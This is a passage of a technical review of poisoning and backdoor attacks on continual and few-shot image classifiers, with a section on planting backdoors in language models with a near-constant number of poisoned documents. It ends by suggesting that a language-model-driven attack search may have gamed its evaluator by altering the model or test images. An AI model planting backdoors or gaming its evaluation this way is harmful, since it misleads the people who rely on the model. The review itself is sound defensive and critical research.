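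The journal version, *Adversary Aware Continual Learning* (2024), reports considerably better robustness for learners that replay stored or generated images, on versions of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. The decoy seems less promising against a conspicuous trigger, which it might not overpower. Guo and colleagues' latent attack used one such trigger, a real orange ball in photographs, and succeeded more than 80% of the time.

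Nguyen and colleagues tested their attack against several older defences on L2P. Neural Cleanse, which searches for a universal trigger, failed to detect the backdoor after the first, fifth and tenth tasks. STRIP, which blends a suspicious image with clean ones and checks whether the prediction stays the same, did not distinguish the backdoored models from clean models.

Ordinary fine-tuning on 1,200 clean images from all the tasks left the attack's success rate at 97% to 99%. This differs from the finding that enough fine-tuning removes a backdoor, perhaps because the defender had so little data or because the frozen model limits what fine-tuning can change.

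Feature shift tuning did remove the backdoor, cutting the attack's success rate to zero. It resets the final classifier and pushes the new weights away from the compromised ones during fine-tuning. But accuracy on clean images fell from about 62% to between 54% and 57% with 1,200 stored images, and to about 41% in one test with 600. The owner also has to store images from every task, which this kind of learner is meant to avoid.

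Nguyen and colleagues suggest two less demanding defences but don't test them. An owner could look for inputs that select the same prompts unusually often, or delete prompts that clean images rarely use. Either might work, because the attack depends on steering triggered images to particular prompts. An attacker who knew about the check could try to spread those images over more prompts.

*Robust Dynamic Expansion for Continual Learning under Backdoor Attacks* (2026) proposes a defence that combines purification with selective recovery. It assumes that the attacker corrupts a small part of a task's data and that the learner has no access to earlier datasets, which is more realistic than requiring it to store clean images from the whole sequence. The learner has to avoid fitting the poisoned examples while it learns the current task and retains the old ones.

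### Counting poison by number

In October 2025, researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and other organisations published *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues). They trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 billion to 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), and found that an attacker needed a nearly constant number of poisoned documents to plant a backdoor, whatever the size of the dataset. The same pattern held when they poisoned fine-tuning data. These results are evidence that a percentage of the dataset is a poor measure of the attacker's budget.

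The largest dataset is about 43 times the size of the smallest. If an attacker's documents contain 100,000 tokens in total, they make up about 0.0017% of the smallest dataset and 0.00004% of the largest. Measured as a percentage, the attack on the largest model looks 43 times easier, but the attacker has to write and place the same number of documents. A fixed percentage of bad data would also be a misleading limit for a defence, since it would allow 43 times as much poison in the largest dataset as in the smallest.

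A likely reason is that clean data seldom contain the trigger, so adding clean documents makes the poison rarer but does little to teach the model to ignore the trigger. By contrast, the blur attack by Pawlak and colleagues had to poison about 90% of the images in a class, because the model can learn from sharp images of that class to recognise it without the false cue. A fixed number of poisoned examples may therefore be a suitable budget for a backdoor but not for an attack meant to cause general damage.

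The image experiments also suggest that an attack can succeed with few poisoned images. Against L2P with ten tasks, Nguyen and colleagues reached a success rate of 92% with five poisoned images and 99.6% with 25. Those 25 images are 0.1% of the training data in ImageNet-R, but about a fifth of an average class. In CUB-200, they are 0.5% of the training data and most of a class.

When a model keeps learning, every clean update lowers the percentage of poison in all the data so far, even if the backdoor is as strong as before. Souly and colleagues' result implies that this dilution alone should not reassure an owner who retrains on the whole collection. The result does not settle what happens when the model sees the poison first and only clean text afterwards, because how long a backdoor lasts cannot be inferred directly from the number of documents needed to plant it. It depends on both the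 number of poisoned examples and the amount of clean training that follows.

Repeated poisoning also makes the sizes of attacks harder to compare. In the permuted MNIST experiment by Umer and colleagues, the attacker altered 1% of the images in each poisoned task. If each task had the full 60,000 images, that is 600 altered images for one poisoned task, 1,200 for two and 2,400 for four. The model misclassified 15%, 17% and 61% of the tagged digits, respectively. The percentage altered per task can't explain this difference because it stayed the same. The total number of altered images doesn't fully explain it either, since the attacker who altered the most images also reinforced the backdoor in four successive updates.

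## Poisoned examples in few-shot classifiers

A few-shot classifier learns each new task from a small support set. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the entire set is 25 images, as many as Nguyen and colleagues' attacker poisoned. An attacker who alters the set wants the classifier to misclassify queries submitted later.

Poisoning the model's earlier training is a different attack. Many few-shot models first undergo meta-training, where they train on thousands of small tasks drawn from classes with many examples. Poisoning that stage could affect every task the model later adapts to, but the attacker would have to corrupt a large public dataset or a published model. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Does Few-shot Learning Suffer from Backdoor Attacks?*, assume that attackers can't do this. They consider the support set more exposed, because someone who needs pictures of a rare species or disease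 may have to accept them from a doubtful source. The attacks below all leave the earlier training clean.

What a poisoned support set can change depends on how the model adapts:

- MAML (model-agnostic meta-learning) takes a few gradient steps on the support set, which change the network's weights.
- Baseline++ keeps its feature extractor and trains a new final layer.
- Simple CNAPs also keeps its trained weights, but a second network reads the support set and computes numbers that rescale and shift the features.
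- Prototypical networks change no weights. They only compute new prototypes.

### Optimising the support set as a whole

Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner (2022), in *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners*, describe an attack called adversarial support poisoning (ASP). The attacker solves

$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert_\infty<\epsilon}\;L\Big(f\big(x^*,\,g(x+\delta,\,y)\big),\,y^*\Big).$$

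Here $x$ and $y$ are the support images and their correct labels, and $g$ is the adaptation step, which turns them into settings for the classifier $f$. The seed queries $x^*$, with labels $y^*$, stand in for the queries that users will submit later. At each step of PGD, the attacker backpropagates through the classifier and the adaptation step to the pixels of all the poisoned images at once. Because the images are optimized jointly, changes to one can make up for shortcomings in the others.

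As with a prototype, the attacker can differentiate exactly through adaptation in Simple CNAPs. (Over several sessions, shifting prototypes can make such gradients unstable.)

Oldewage and colleagues compare ASP with the swap attack, which needs less computation. The attacker makes ordinary adversarial examples by perturbing query images until a model that has already adapted misclassifies them, then puts these images into the support set. The procedure does not account for how the model learns.

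The main tests used Simple CNAPs on Meta-Dataset, a collection of image datasets. The attacker altered 20% of the images in every class, by up to 5% of the brightness range. The table gives accuracy for some of the datasets and the average over all ten.

| Dataset | Clean | ASP, seed queries | ASP, new queries | Swap, new queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 52.2% | 1.5% | 14.8% | 42.8% |
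| Aircraft | 78.5% | 0.0% | 7.2% | 65.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 64.6% | 1.6% | 13.5% | 51.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 53.5% | 2.4% | 7.7% | 25.0% |
| MNIST | 90.3% | 58.8% | 68.9% | 85.8% |
| Average of ten | 65.3% | 11.7% | 21.3% | 51.2% |

ASP reduced accuracy on new queries by 44 points on average, compared with 14 for the swap attack. Joint optimisation is therefore far stronger when the attacker has full access to the model. ASP also overfits somewhat to the seed queries, where it does more damage than on new ones. On CIFAR-10, the model's accuracy was far below chance on the seed queries but about at chance on the new ones.

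Oldewage and colleagues give the attacker's budget as a percentage of the support set. A support set in Meta-Dataset can hold up to 500 images, so the attacker may have altered as many as 100, far more than "few-shot" suggests. They also report similar outcomes for MAML, prototypical networks and the original CNAPs, but give figures only for Simple CNAPs.

### Transfer to other models

An attacker rarely has the victim's model, so Oldewage and colleagues next designed the poison on one version of Simple CNAPs and used it on others. ASP lost its lead, which they had expected it to keep because the versions learned in the same way and differed only in their feature extractors.

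| Data and largest change per pixel | Model that learns from the poison | Clean | ASP | Swap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, 30% | The attacker's own | 54.5% | 3.6% | 6.6% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | Same extractor, no rescaling of features | 50.5% | 32.7% | 28.2% |
| CIFAR-100, 30% | Separately trained extractor | 40.1% | 28.9% | 29.9% |
| ImageNet, 10% | The attacker's own | 54.1% | 16.0% | 50.9% |
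| ImageNet, 10% | Same extractor, with rescaling of features | 58.1% | 46.2% | 41.1% |
| ImageNet, 10% | Separately trained extractor | 45.7% | 41.8% | 35.7% |

In the CIFAR-100 rows, the attacker poisoned half of the support set. On ImageNet, the swap attack transferred better than ASP by five or six points, with error margins of less than one point. So the conclusion that ASP transfers no better than swapping, if anything, understates the swap attack's advantage.

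Oldewage and colleagues considered two explanations and tried to remedy both. The two models may draw the boundaries between classes in different places, or the poison may fit the attacker's model and support set too closely. Relabelling the support images with the victim's predictions, so that the attacker's model imitates the victim, reduced accuracy under ASP from 28.9% to 19.2% on the separately trained extractor. But accuracy fell almost as far under the swap attack, to 21.4%, and relabelling requires the attacker to have the victim's predictions. Starting ASP from swap images, varying the clean images during the optimisation, and randomly switching off parts of the attacker's model made little or no difference.

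The overfitting explanation is still plausible, although the failed remedies count against it. Simple CNAPs summarises the whole support set, so the effect of each poisoned image depends on how the model represents all the others. An ordinary adversarial example depends less on other images, which may be why it still works on a different model.

The swap results on ImageNet are odd, however, because the images lowered accuracy by about three points on the attacker's own model but by 17 and 10 points on the other two. Oldewage and colleagues don't compare either attack with random noise of the same size, so part of the damage could come simply from training on degraded images.

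The static benchmark of Schwarzschild and colleagues showed a similar gap between known and unknown feature extractors. The damage to few-shot learners also shrinks quickly as the attacker's budget decreases. When the attacker poisoned 20% of a CIFAR-100 support set and varied the clean images, the separately trained model's accuracy fell from 55.1% to 51.7% under ASP and to 48.4% under the swap attack, even though each pixel could change by 30% of the brightness range.

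### Attackers without query images, and attacks on one class

ASP needs labelled images of the right classes to serve as seed queries, whereas the attacker in *Yet Meta Learning Can Adapt Fast, It Can Also Break Easily* (2020) has only the support set. Tan, Chong and colleagues (2020), in *Detection of Adversarial Supports in Few-shot Classifiers Using Self-Similarity and Filtering*, explain that this attack also extends PGD, but uses the loss on the support images instead of the loss on queries. With one or five images per class, the support loss is probably a poor substitute. Even ASP, which has separate seed queries, did noticeably less damage on new queries than on the seed queries.

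Tan and colleagues consider an attacker who knows the model fully and replaces all the support images of one class to make the classifier fail on that class. At each optimisation step, the attacker draws the other classes at random so that the poison works whichever classes appear beside the target. In 5-way 5-shot tests, the PGD version of the attack succeeded very often when new tasks reused the same poisoned images, and less often when the attacker added the stored perturbations to new images of the class.

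### Backdoors in the support set

Liu and colleagues first tried six existing backdoor attacks on Baseline++ with five images per class. When only a few images were poisoned, the model learned the classes but not the trigger. Poisoning more images made it learn the trigger but lowered its accuracy on clean images. The attacks were also easy to see, since one mislabelled image per class is a fifth of the support set.

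Their own attack leaves every label correct and hides the trigger until test time. It has three steps:

1. The attacker designs a small patch that moves an image's features as far as possible from where they were. The patch covers 16 × 16 pixels of an 84 × 84 image.
2. The attacker perturbs the target class's support images so that their features move towards those of images with the patch. The support images of the other classes get perturbations that move their features away. No pixel changes by more than 8/255, and a penalty keeps the features fairly close to the originals.
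3. After the model has adapted to these images, the attacker adds the patch to a query, and the model tends to assign it to the target class.

The table gives results for 5-way 5-shot tasks on miniImageNet.

| Learner | Accuracy, clean support set | Accuracy, poisoned support set | Success, new attack | Success, best earlier attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline++ | 71.4% | 65.5% | 89.1% | 69.8% |
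| MAML | 65.2% | 63.6% | 81.2% | 77.1% |
| Prototypical network | 69.9% | 61.6% | 60.1% | 21.1% |

Few-shot learners are not immune to backdoors, but the finding that earlier attacks fail against them is too broad. On MAML, one earlier attack did almost as well as the newer one, though it lowered accuracy more and its trigger was visible. Prototypical networks were the most resistant, which Liu and colleagues attribute to the fact that these networks do not train on the support set.

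The attacker needs a great deal of access, because the attack perturbs every support image and requires the same pre-trained model as the victim. Liu and colleagues leave attacks without access to that model to future work, and the transfer results for ASP suggest that such attacks would be considerably harder.

The backdoor worked 77.1% of the time with a single image per class. It still worked after ten passes of further training on clean images, succeeding more than 80% of the time when these were the original support images and 77.5% of the time when they came from another dataset.

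### Detecting a poisoned class

Tan and colleagues' defence uses the fact that any support image can also serve as a query. The owner takes the five images of a class, sets one aside as a query $Q$, and keeps the other four as a small support set $S$. The owner then filters the four images to remove fine perturbations and measures how much the scores for $Q$ change:

$$U=\big\lVert h(r(S),Q)-h(S,Q)\big\rVert_1.$$

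Here $r$ is the filter and $h$ gives the classifier's scores. Filtering clean images should have little effect on the scores, so $U$ stays small. Poisoned images match one another closely because of their perturbations. Filtering four of them breaks the match with the fifth, so $U$ rises. The owner sets the alarm threshold using clean images.

The best filter was an autoencoder, a network that compresses and rebuilds an image. Tan and colleagues trained it to preserve the features that the few-shot model uses. Its detection AUROC, the chance that a poisoned set scores higher than a clean one, was between 0.974 and 0.999 for two learners, two datasets and two attacks. A version that checked only whether the predicted label changed was much less reliable, with an AUROC as low as 0.326, because the few-shot model's output scores can shift a lot without changing the label.

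In every test, the attacker had poisoned all five images of the class, so the results don't show whether the method would detect one poisoned image among four clean ones. Tan and colleagues also didn't test an attacker who knew about the filter and designed perturbations to survive it. The method needs at least two images per class, since a single image can't be split into support and query. *Towards A Conceptually Simple Defensive Approach for Few-shot classifiers* (Tan, Chong and colleagues, 2021), an extended version of the paper, adds prototypical networks and more attack strengths, and reports good detection in these settings too.

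### What a median can guarantee

A certified defence comes with a proof that no attack within a stated budget can change the prediction. *FCert* (Wang, Zou and Jia, 2024) proposes one for classifiers built on a frozen foundation model, a large pre-trained network that extracts the features. FCert measures the distance from the query to each of a class's $K$ support images, rather than averaging their features into a prototype. It discards an equal number of the largest and smallest distances, averages the rest, and chooses the class with the smallest average. If it discards as many as possible and $K$ is odd, only the median remains.

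Suppose a query's distances to the five images of the correct class are 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The mean and the median are both 3. If an attacker moves the nearest image to a distance of 100, the mean rises to 22.8, but the median rises only to 4. Moving the next nearest image to 100 raises the median to 5, which is still one of the clean distances. After a third image is moved, the distances are 4, 5, 100, 100 and 100, and the attacker can set the median by choosing how far to move the images.

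A median over $K$ examples can withstand poisoning of fewer than $K/2$ of them, which means at most four of ten, two of five or one of three. With a single image, the median is that image's distance, so an attacker who poisons the image controls the median completely.

Limiting how far the median can move doesn't guarantee the right prediction, because another class's median may be only slightly larger. Suppose the distances to a wrong class are 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, with a median of 6. If the attacker can poison one image in each class, the correct class's median can rise from 3 to at most 4 and the wrong class's can fall no lower than 5, so the prediction holds. With two in each class, the correct median can rise to 5 and the wrong one can fall to 4, so the prediction can change. If the attacker can poison only two images in total, the prediction holds. At worst, the correct and wrong medians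 are 5 and 6 if both images are in the correct class, 4 and 5 if there is one in each class, and 3 and 4 if both are in the wrong class.

Wang and colleagues prove that this bound is tight. An attacker who poisons one more image than the certificate allows can change the prediction or force a tie, for example by replacing some support images with copies of others.

The certificate allows for an attacker who knows everything and can change the chosen images and labels in any way. It assumes that the feature extractor is clean and that the number of images in each class doesn't change, but the owner doesn't need a clean support set. If the prediction from a possibly poisoned set is certified against two changes, and the attacker made at most two, the original set would have given the same prediction. That prediction could still be wrong, so researchers report certified accuracy, the share of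 queries that the model classifies correctly and with a certificate.

### Using the class names as well

CLIP, a foundation model from OpenAI, places images and text in the same feature space, so the name of a class is also evidence about what its images look like. An attacker who controls the support images can't change the name's feature vector. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, use this in a method called LeFCert, which gives class $c$ the score

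$$R^c=\sum_{i=M+1}^{K-M}p_i^c+\lambda\,\bar q^{\,c}\,d\big(\phi(x),t_c\big)$$

and chooses the lowest. The first term adds up the sorted distances $p_i^c$ from the query to the support images, without the $M$ largest and $M$ smallest. In the second term, $d(\phi(x),t_c)$ is the distance from the query to the class's text, and $\bar q^{\,c}$ is the trimmed average distance from the support images to that text. (Lai and colleagues intend the text to count for more when the support images lie close to it, but in this formula the multiplier $\bar q^{\,c}$ grows as they move away.)

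The table gives certified accuracy on CIFAR-FS, a few-shot version of CIFAR-100, with five classes and ten images per class. The budget is the total number of poisoned images.

| Method | No poison | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among the nearest support images | 80% | 76% | 48% | 0% |
| Vote among classifiers trained on separate parts of the support set | 88% | 86% | 60% | 0% |
| FCert | 88% | 84% | 72% | 0% |
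| LeFCert | 98% | 98% | 96% | 0% |
| LeFCert with added noise | 76% | 70% | 44% | 6% |
| LeFCert with added noise, then denoising | 68% | 52% | 38% | 24% |

The certified accuracy of both FCert and LeFCert drops to zero at five poisoned images, enough for an attacker to control half of one class by putting them all in it. The figures for fewer poisoned images are imprecise because they come from ten tasks with five queries each, so each query image changes accuracy by two percentage points. In a larger test with 500 queries, all from one set of five classes, LeFCert still did better, with 90% certified accuracy at four poisoned images compared with 37% for FCert.

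That test also included a version of LeFCert that certifies all the queries together. The ordinary certificate treats each query separately, as if the attacker could poison a different set of images for each one. In reality, the attacker has to use the same poisoned support set for all of them. Accounting for this raised LeFCert's certified accuracy from 90% to 94%.

The versions with noise can certify robustness even when more than half of a class's examples are poisoned, because they make the stronger assumption that each poisoned image stays within a Euclidean distance of 0.1 from the original. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, this is a tiny change. Altering every value in a CIFAR-FS image by 8/255, the limit in Liu and colleagues' backdoor, gives a distance of about 1.7. These certificates therefore don't cover most of the attacks described above.

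They also reduce clean accuracy the most, by 22 points with noise and 30 with denoising on CIFAR-FS. On tieredImageNet, a larger dataset, denoising lowered it by only two points, but ten tasks took about an hour instead of five seconds. Trimming alone seems to reduce clean accuracy only slightly. Wang and colleagues report that FCert is as accurate as standard few-shot classifiers when nobody attacks, but Lai and colleagues' comparison includes no undefended classifier, so it can't confirm this for LeFCert.

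The comparison also leaves out CLIP used with only the class names. Lai and colleagues describe its accuracy as limited, but it uses no support images, so support-set poisoning could not change its predictions. It would be a useful alternative in a one-shot task, where a median offers no protection, if the owner doesn't trust the single image.

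## Gradient attacks on few-shot class-incremental learning

In few-shot class-incremental learning (FSCIL), the classifier keeps the prototype of each new class for every later session, so a successful attack on the class's few training images can do lasting damage. Each altered image has more influence when data are scarce, but a gradient computed from so few images gives the attacker less information about how to alter them.

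### Influence and sampling error

Moving one of a class's $K$ training images by a distance $d$ in feature space moves the prototype by $d/K$, so the same change to one image moves the prototype 100 times as far in a class of five images as in a class of 500.

The attacker's information also becomes less accurate with fewer images, but more slowly. An average over $K$ images has a standard error of $\sigma/\sqrt{K}$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the individual values, so the error with five images is ten times as large as with 500.

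To see how the two effects combine, treat the gradient from a single image as the true direction plus an error. Suppose the error is five times as long as the true gradient and at right angles to it, which is roughly what happens to random errors in a space with many dimensions. Averaging over $K$ images divides the error by $\sqrt{K}$, and the angle $\alpha$ between the estimated direction and the true one satisfies

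$$\cos\alpha=\frac{1}{\sqrt{1+25/K}}.$$

The cosine is 0.41 for five images and 0.98 for 500, so with five images less than half of each movement goes in the useful direction. But if the attacker can alter only one image, that image has a hundred times as much influence on the prototype among five images as among 500, so the prototype's useful movement is about 42 times as large.

The advantage disappears if the attacker can alter every image, because moving all $K$ images by $d$ in the same direction moves the prototype by $d$, whatever $K$ is. The attacker with five images still has a poorer direction, and so gets about 42% of the useful movement. In this simple model, having few images helps an attacker who can alter a fixed number of them and hinders one who can alter a fixed share.

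The size of the error in this example is an assumption, and an attacker may be able to reduce it. An attacker who has collected other pictures of the class can use them, along with the five images that carry the poison, to estimate the gradient, much as Oldewage and colleagues' attacker used separate seed queries.

### Perturbations that cancel out

The calculation above assumes that all the altered images move in the same direction. An attacker who runs PGD separately on each image has no reason to expect this. If the new class is fox, PGD might push one image towards the wolves, another towards the dogs and a third towards the cats. The prototype moves only by the average of these movements. If five movements of length $d$ are at right angles to one another, their average has length of only about $0.45d$.

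The movements can even cancel out completely. For example, five images at positions 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 on a line have an average position of 3. An attack that pushes each image away from the centre of its class might double its distance from that centre, moving the images to −1, 1, 3, 5 and 7. Four of the five now look less typical of the class, but the average is still 3.

This could succeed as an attack at test time, because the classifier processes each image separately, but as poison it does not change the prototype. Many FSCIL learners also compare features by the angle between them (cosine similarity), so changing only the prototype's length does not affect their predictions.

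An attacker can avoid this cancellation by optimising all the images together, as Oldewage and colleagues did for support sets, or by moving them all towards one chosen point, as in feature collision. Cancellation is therefore a weakness of using a test-time attack unchanged as poison, and gradients may still be useful when data are scarce.

### Perturbations that go stale

A perturbation designed for one version of a model may not work on the next. In *Improving Sustainability of Adversarial Examples in Class-Incremental Learning*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) measured how quickly perturbations added to test images stop working. Their attacker has access to the model after it has learned its first ten classes and knows the names of the later classes, but has none of the training data. The attacker computes a single perturbation meant to make the model assign any test image to one chosen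 class from the first ten. The model then learns ten new classes in each of nine further updates.

A version of FGSM with momentum, which takes several steps and carries part of each into the next, succeeded 21.6% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 20.8% on ImageNet-100. These rates are averages over nine learners and all ten versions of each model, including the version the attacker designed the perturbation for. Another attack, designed to imitate the target class's general appearance, kept its success rate above 20% for at most 30 new classes. Liu and colleagues attribute the decline to drift, meaning that each update changes where the model places images of the old classes.

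Their own attack uses CLIP as a fixed reference. The perturbation has to make images resemble the target class according to both CLIP and the first version of the victim. This raised average success to 50.1% on CIFAR-100 and 29.7% on ImageNet-100. The reported average improvement of 31 points is over the mean of six earlier attacks, several of which hardly worked. The improvement over the best earlier attack was 18 points on CIFAR-100 and 9 on ImageNet-100. Success varied a lot with the target, from 18% for "cloud" to 87% for "bicycle" in tests on five of the learners. Each pixel could change by up to 32/255, four times the limit in the static benchmark.

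These results apply only indirectly to poisoning. A test-time perturbation has to fool every later version of the model, whereas a poisoned image only has to work when the model trains on it, though the resulting change in the model has to last. Staleness is mainly a problem for an attacker who prepares images long before the owner uses them, such as a supplier who designs poison for today's model and delivers images that enter training three updates later.

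How quickly a perturbation loses its effect also depends on the learner. On CIFAR-100, the momentum attack averaged 7.3% against a learner with no protection against forgetting and 44.2% against PodNet, which uses distillation to train the new model to match the old one's outputs. This fits the drift explanation, but the attack averaged only 17.9% against iCaRL, which also uses distillation. Forgetting may also account for some of the decline, as Liu and colleagues suggest for the unprotected learner, which classified few images correctly by the end and so may rarely have predicted the attacker's class.

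Drift should matter much less in the many FSCIL learners that freeze their feature extractor after the base session. A frozen extractor maps an image to the same features in every session, so a perturbation that moves the image to a particular place in feature space continues to do so. However, each session adds prototypes that may compete with the one the attacker wanted to exploit.

### What poison can reach when the features are frozen

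The main target in the experiments below is the frozen learner CLOSER. Oh, Baik and Lee (2024) train its feature extractor to spread out the images within each base class while keeping different classes close together, which they found makes the features more useful for new classes. They then freeze the extractor and represent each class by its prototype. CLOSER assigns a test image to the class whose prototype is at the smallest angle to the image's features.

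An attacker who can alter only the later sessions can't change the extractor or the base prototypes, but can still shift the prototypes of new classes, which may cause the model to assign base-class images to those new classes.

Damage to the new classes alone can't lower overall accuracy by much. On miniImageNet without an attacker, CLOSER finishes with 72.0% accuracy on the 60 base classes and 25.3% on the 40 new ones, so the new classes contribute only 10.1 of the 53.3 points of overall accuracy. They contribute even less in two other learners that Oh and colleagues tested, 7.4 points in SAVC and 4.7 in CLOM. Losing every new class would therefore seem to lower overall accuracy less in those learners.

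Some frozen learners may give the attacker more influence over the base classes. In *Adaptive Decision Boundary for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2025) multiply each class's cosine similarity by a number learned during training. In later sessions, the old multipliers stay fixed and the learner trains the new ones on the few new images. Suppose a base image has a similarity of 0.8 to its own class and 0.5 to a new class. The classifier answers correctly if the multipliers are equal, but it chooses the new class if that class's multiplier is more than 1.6 times the old one. Poisoned images that are hard to recognise might lead training to raise the new multiplier. A loss term in the method should limit this increase, but Li and colleagues tested the method only on clean data.

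### Searching for attacks with a language model

Kang, Wu and Wang argue that human-designed attacks suit FSCIL poorly because they either fail to harm the base classes or need a lot of expert labour. The labour objection is weak for FGSM and PGD, which are available in standard software such as the toolbox that Kluss and Bunzel used. The objection about base classes matters more, since those classes account for most of the accuracy.

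Their method, ACraft, has a language model write an initial set of attack programs and then improve them by trial and error. An evaluator runs each program against the learner and gives it a score that rises with the damage and falls with the attack's cost. It penalizes programs that fail to run. The language model then writes new programs based on earlier ones, and the highest-scoring programs from both generations go on to the next round.

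A second, trained component controls how the language model is prompted for the new programs. It takes as input the average and spread of the current scores and its own recent choices, then selects the type of change to request and the earlier programs to include in the prompt. Its reward is the average score of the resulting programs. Kang, Wu and Wang train it with proximal policy optimization, a reinforcement learning method that limits how much each update can change the component's behaviour. The search ends when the average score stops improving or after a fixed number of rounds. With GPT-4o-mini as the language model, the search took 47 minutes.

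The attacker needs a copy of the learner and a way to measure its accuracy, so an outsider who only supplies images could not carry out this attack. However, a search of this kind doesn't need a gradient, because it can judge a program by the accuracy of the finished classifier. It therefore doesn't have to assume that images which fool a trained model will also do damage in training. If the same test images were used to guide the search and measure the final results, the search may have fitted the attack to those images, though this alone could hardly explain the very large losses reported.

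### PGD may have done most of the damage it could

On miniImageNet, CLOSER averages 62.78% over its nine sessions without an attack. The average falls to 58.01% under FGSM, 58.00% under PGD and 17.13% under the searched attack. The loss of less than five points under PGD may understate that attack's strength, because the average includes the base session, which no attack touched, and the new classes had little accuracy to lose.

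If the model misclassified every image of the new classes and kept its original 76.02% accuracy on the base classes, its final accuracy would be 60% of 76.02%, or 45.6%, assuming that every class has the same number of test images. Under PGD, its final accuracy was 45.87%. In the earlier sessions, accuracy under PGD was up to 1.8 points lower than the same calculation gives.

| Attack | Base session, 60 classes | Session 1, 65 classes | Session 4, 80 classes | Session 8, 100 classes |
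|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6 | 46.5 | 49.4 | 53.3 |
| PGD | 45.6 | 44.5 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| Searched attack | 45.6 | 7.9 | 7.9 | 8.0 |

Over the eight sessions, the model gains almost eight classes' worth of correct answers without an attack and almost none under PGD. Under PGD, it ends with about as many correct answers as it would have if it had learned none of the 40 new classes and forgotten nothing about the base classes.

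Overall accuracy can't prove that this is what happened, because a model with 60% accuracy on the base classes and 24.7% on the new ones would also score 45.9%. But Kang, Wu and Wang found that such attacks fail on base classes, which supports the simpler reading. That reading would also explain why FGSM and PGD were almost equally effective, although PGD is normally the stronger attack at test time. After accuracy on the new classes had collapsed, neither attack would have been able to lower overall accuracy much further.

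On this reading, the experiment is poor evidence that gradient attacks fail when data are scarce. Sampling error and cancellation may have made PGD less efficient, but it still seems to have blocked most of the new learning. It seems to have done little harm to the base classes, as one would expect with a frozen extractor and clean base prototypes.

### Inconsistent figures for the searched attack

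The case for the searched attack depends on its much larger effect, but Kang, Wu and Wang report that effect inconsistently. Their table gives an average accuracy of 17.13% under attack, while the text gives 23.10% and a loss of 39.68 points. Accuracy in individual sessions is roughly 12% to 23% according to the text, but falls from 12.20% to 7.96% in the table.

A further test with six language models suggests an explanation. The reported average "attack drop" over four runs with GPT-4o-mini is 53.7 points. This can't be the loss in last-session accuracy, because the clean model's accuracy in that session was only 53.3%. It can't be the loss in average accuracy either, because the drop in some runs exceeds 54.3 points, the most an attack could cause without changing the base session.

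For the searched attack, the main table calculates the loss by subtracting the average accuracy after poisoning from the base-session accuracy. If the losses in the runs were calculated the same way, the four GPT-4o-mini runs left an average accuracy of 22.3%, close to the 23.10% in the text, and the typical loss would be about 40 points. The 17.13% in the table would then come from an unusually successful run, since it is lower than the accuracy left by any of the 24 runs in the comparison of language models.

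By the same calculation, the language model's advantage over PGD is much smaller without the full search. Kang, Wu and Wang report a drop of 19.1 points for a version they call naive, which would mean an average accuracy of 56.9%, only about one point below PGD's.

The results reported for the comparison attacks also have problems. The rows for C&W and DeepFool, two methods for finding small input changes that alter a classifier's answer, are identical to two decimal places in every session. One may be a copy of the other. The loss printed for both is 1.68 points, but the averages in the table give 2.68.

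#### Four learners that appear to be one

Kang, Wu and Wang report that the searched attack also works on four other learners, which they call Limit, Approximation, OrCo and Tri-WE. All four start at exactly 84.13% in the base session, which is very unlikely for separately designed methods.

The clean results for Kang, Wu and Wang's four learners appear to come from a single method. *Tripartite Weight-Space Ensemble for Few-Shot Class-Incremental Learning* (2025) introduces Tri-WE, which protects old classes by blending the classifier's weights from the base session, the previous session and the current one. The paper also tests variants that blend different parts of the network, and four of these have the same accuracy as the four learners in all nine sessions.

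| Name in Kang, Wu and Wang's table | Clean average | Tri-WE variant with the same results |
|---|---|---|
| Limit | 67.96% | Blends the last block of the feature extractor and the classifier |
| Approximation | 65.88% | Blends all four blocks but not the classifier |
| OrCo | 67.38% | Blends the last three blocks and the classifier |
| Tri-WE | 70.62% | Blends only the classifier |

Other published figures for OrCo differ. In the Tri-WE paper, OrCo's accuracy falls from 83.30% to 58.08% over the nine sessions. It fell from 83.22% to 57.62% when Li and colleagues ran OrCo's official code, and it falls from 84.13% to 55.33% in Kang, Wu and Wang's table.

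The clean rows therefore support, at most, a comparison of four versions of Tri-WE. It is unclear which learners produced the rows under attack. The averages printed for those rows are also 2.2 to 2.7 points lower than the averages calculated from the session figures beside them. These errors make the table poor evidence that the attack works on other learners, though they don't prove that it fails.

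#### How did the base classes collapse?

The hardest result to explain is the loss of accuracy on the base classes. After the first poisoned session, CLOSER's overall accuracy was 12.20% on 65 classes. Accuracy on the base classes therefore fell from 76.0% to at most about 13%, which assumes that every correct answer was for a base class.

In a five-shot session, the attacker has 25 images of five new classes. If the extractor and the base prototypes stayed clean, most images of the 60 base classes would have had to be closer in angle to one of five misplaced new prototypes than to the correct prototype. Longer prototypes wouldn't help the attacker, because cosine similarity ignores length. CLOSER keeps its classes close together, which might make such misclassification easier, but misclassifying so many images from so many classes with five prototypes seems very difficult.

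The damage also hardly changes after the first session. The model keeps getting the equivalent of 7.8 to 8.0 classes right, while the number of new prototypes grows from five to 40. If the model were assigning base images to misplaced prototypes, each session should add to the harm. It looks more like one early change ruined most of the model's old knowledge, and the model also failed almost completely on every new class.

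Ordinary forgetting doesn't produce this pattern either. With no attacker, a version of Tri-WE without weight blending or distillation fell to 16.73% accuracy over eight sessions, but it still had 80.55% after the first. In the row labelled Tri-WE, the searched attack reduced accuracy to 20.35% in one session.

The attack program may have changed something besides the new training images, such as the extractor, the base prototypes or the test images. A search that rewards lower accuracy will keep any program that achieves it, even one that breaks the rules, unless the evaluator prevents this. Changing the extractor or the base prototypes would be tampering directly with the model, and changing the test images would be evasion. Neither would show that poisoning a few training images can destroy the base classes.

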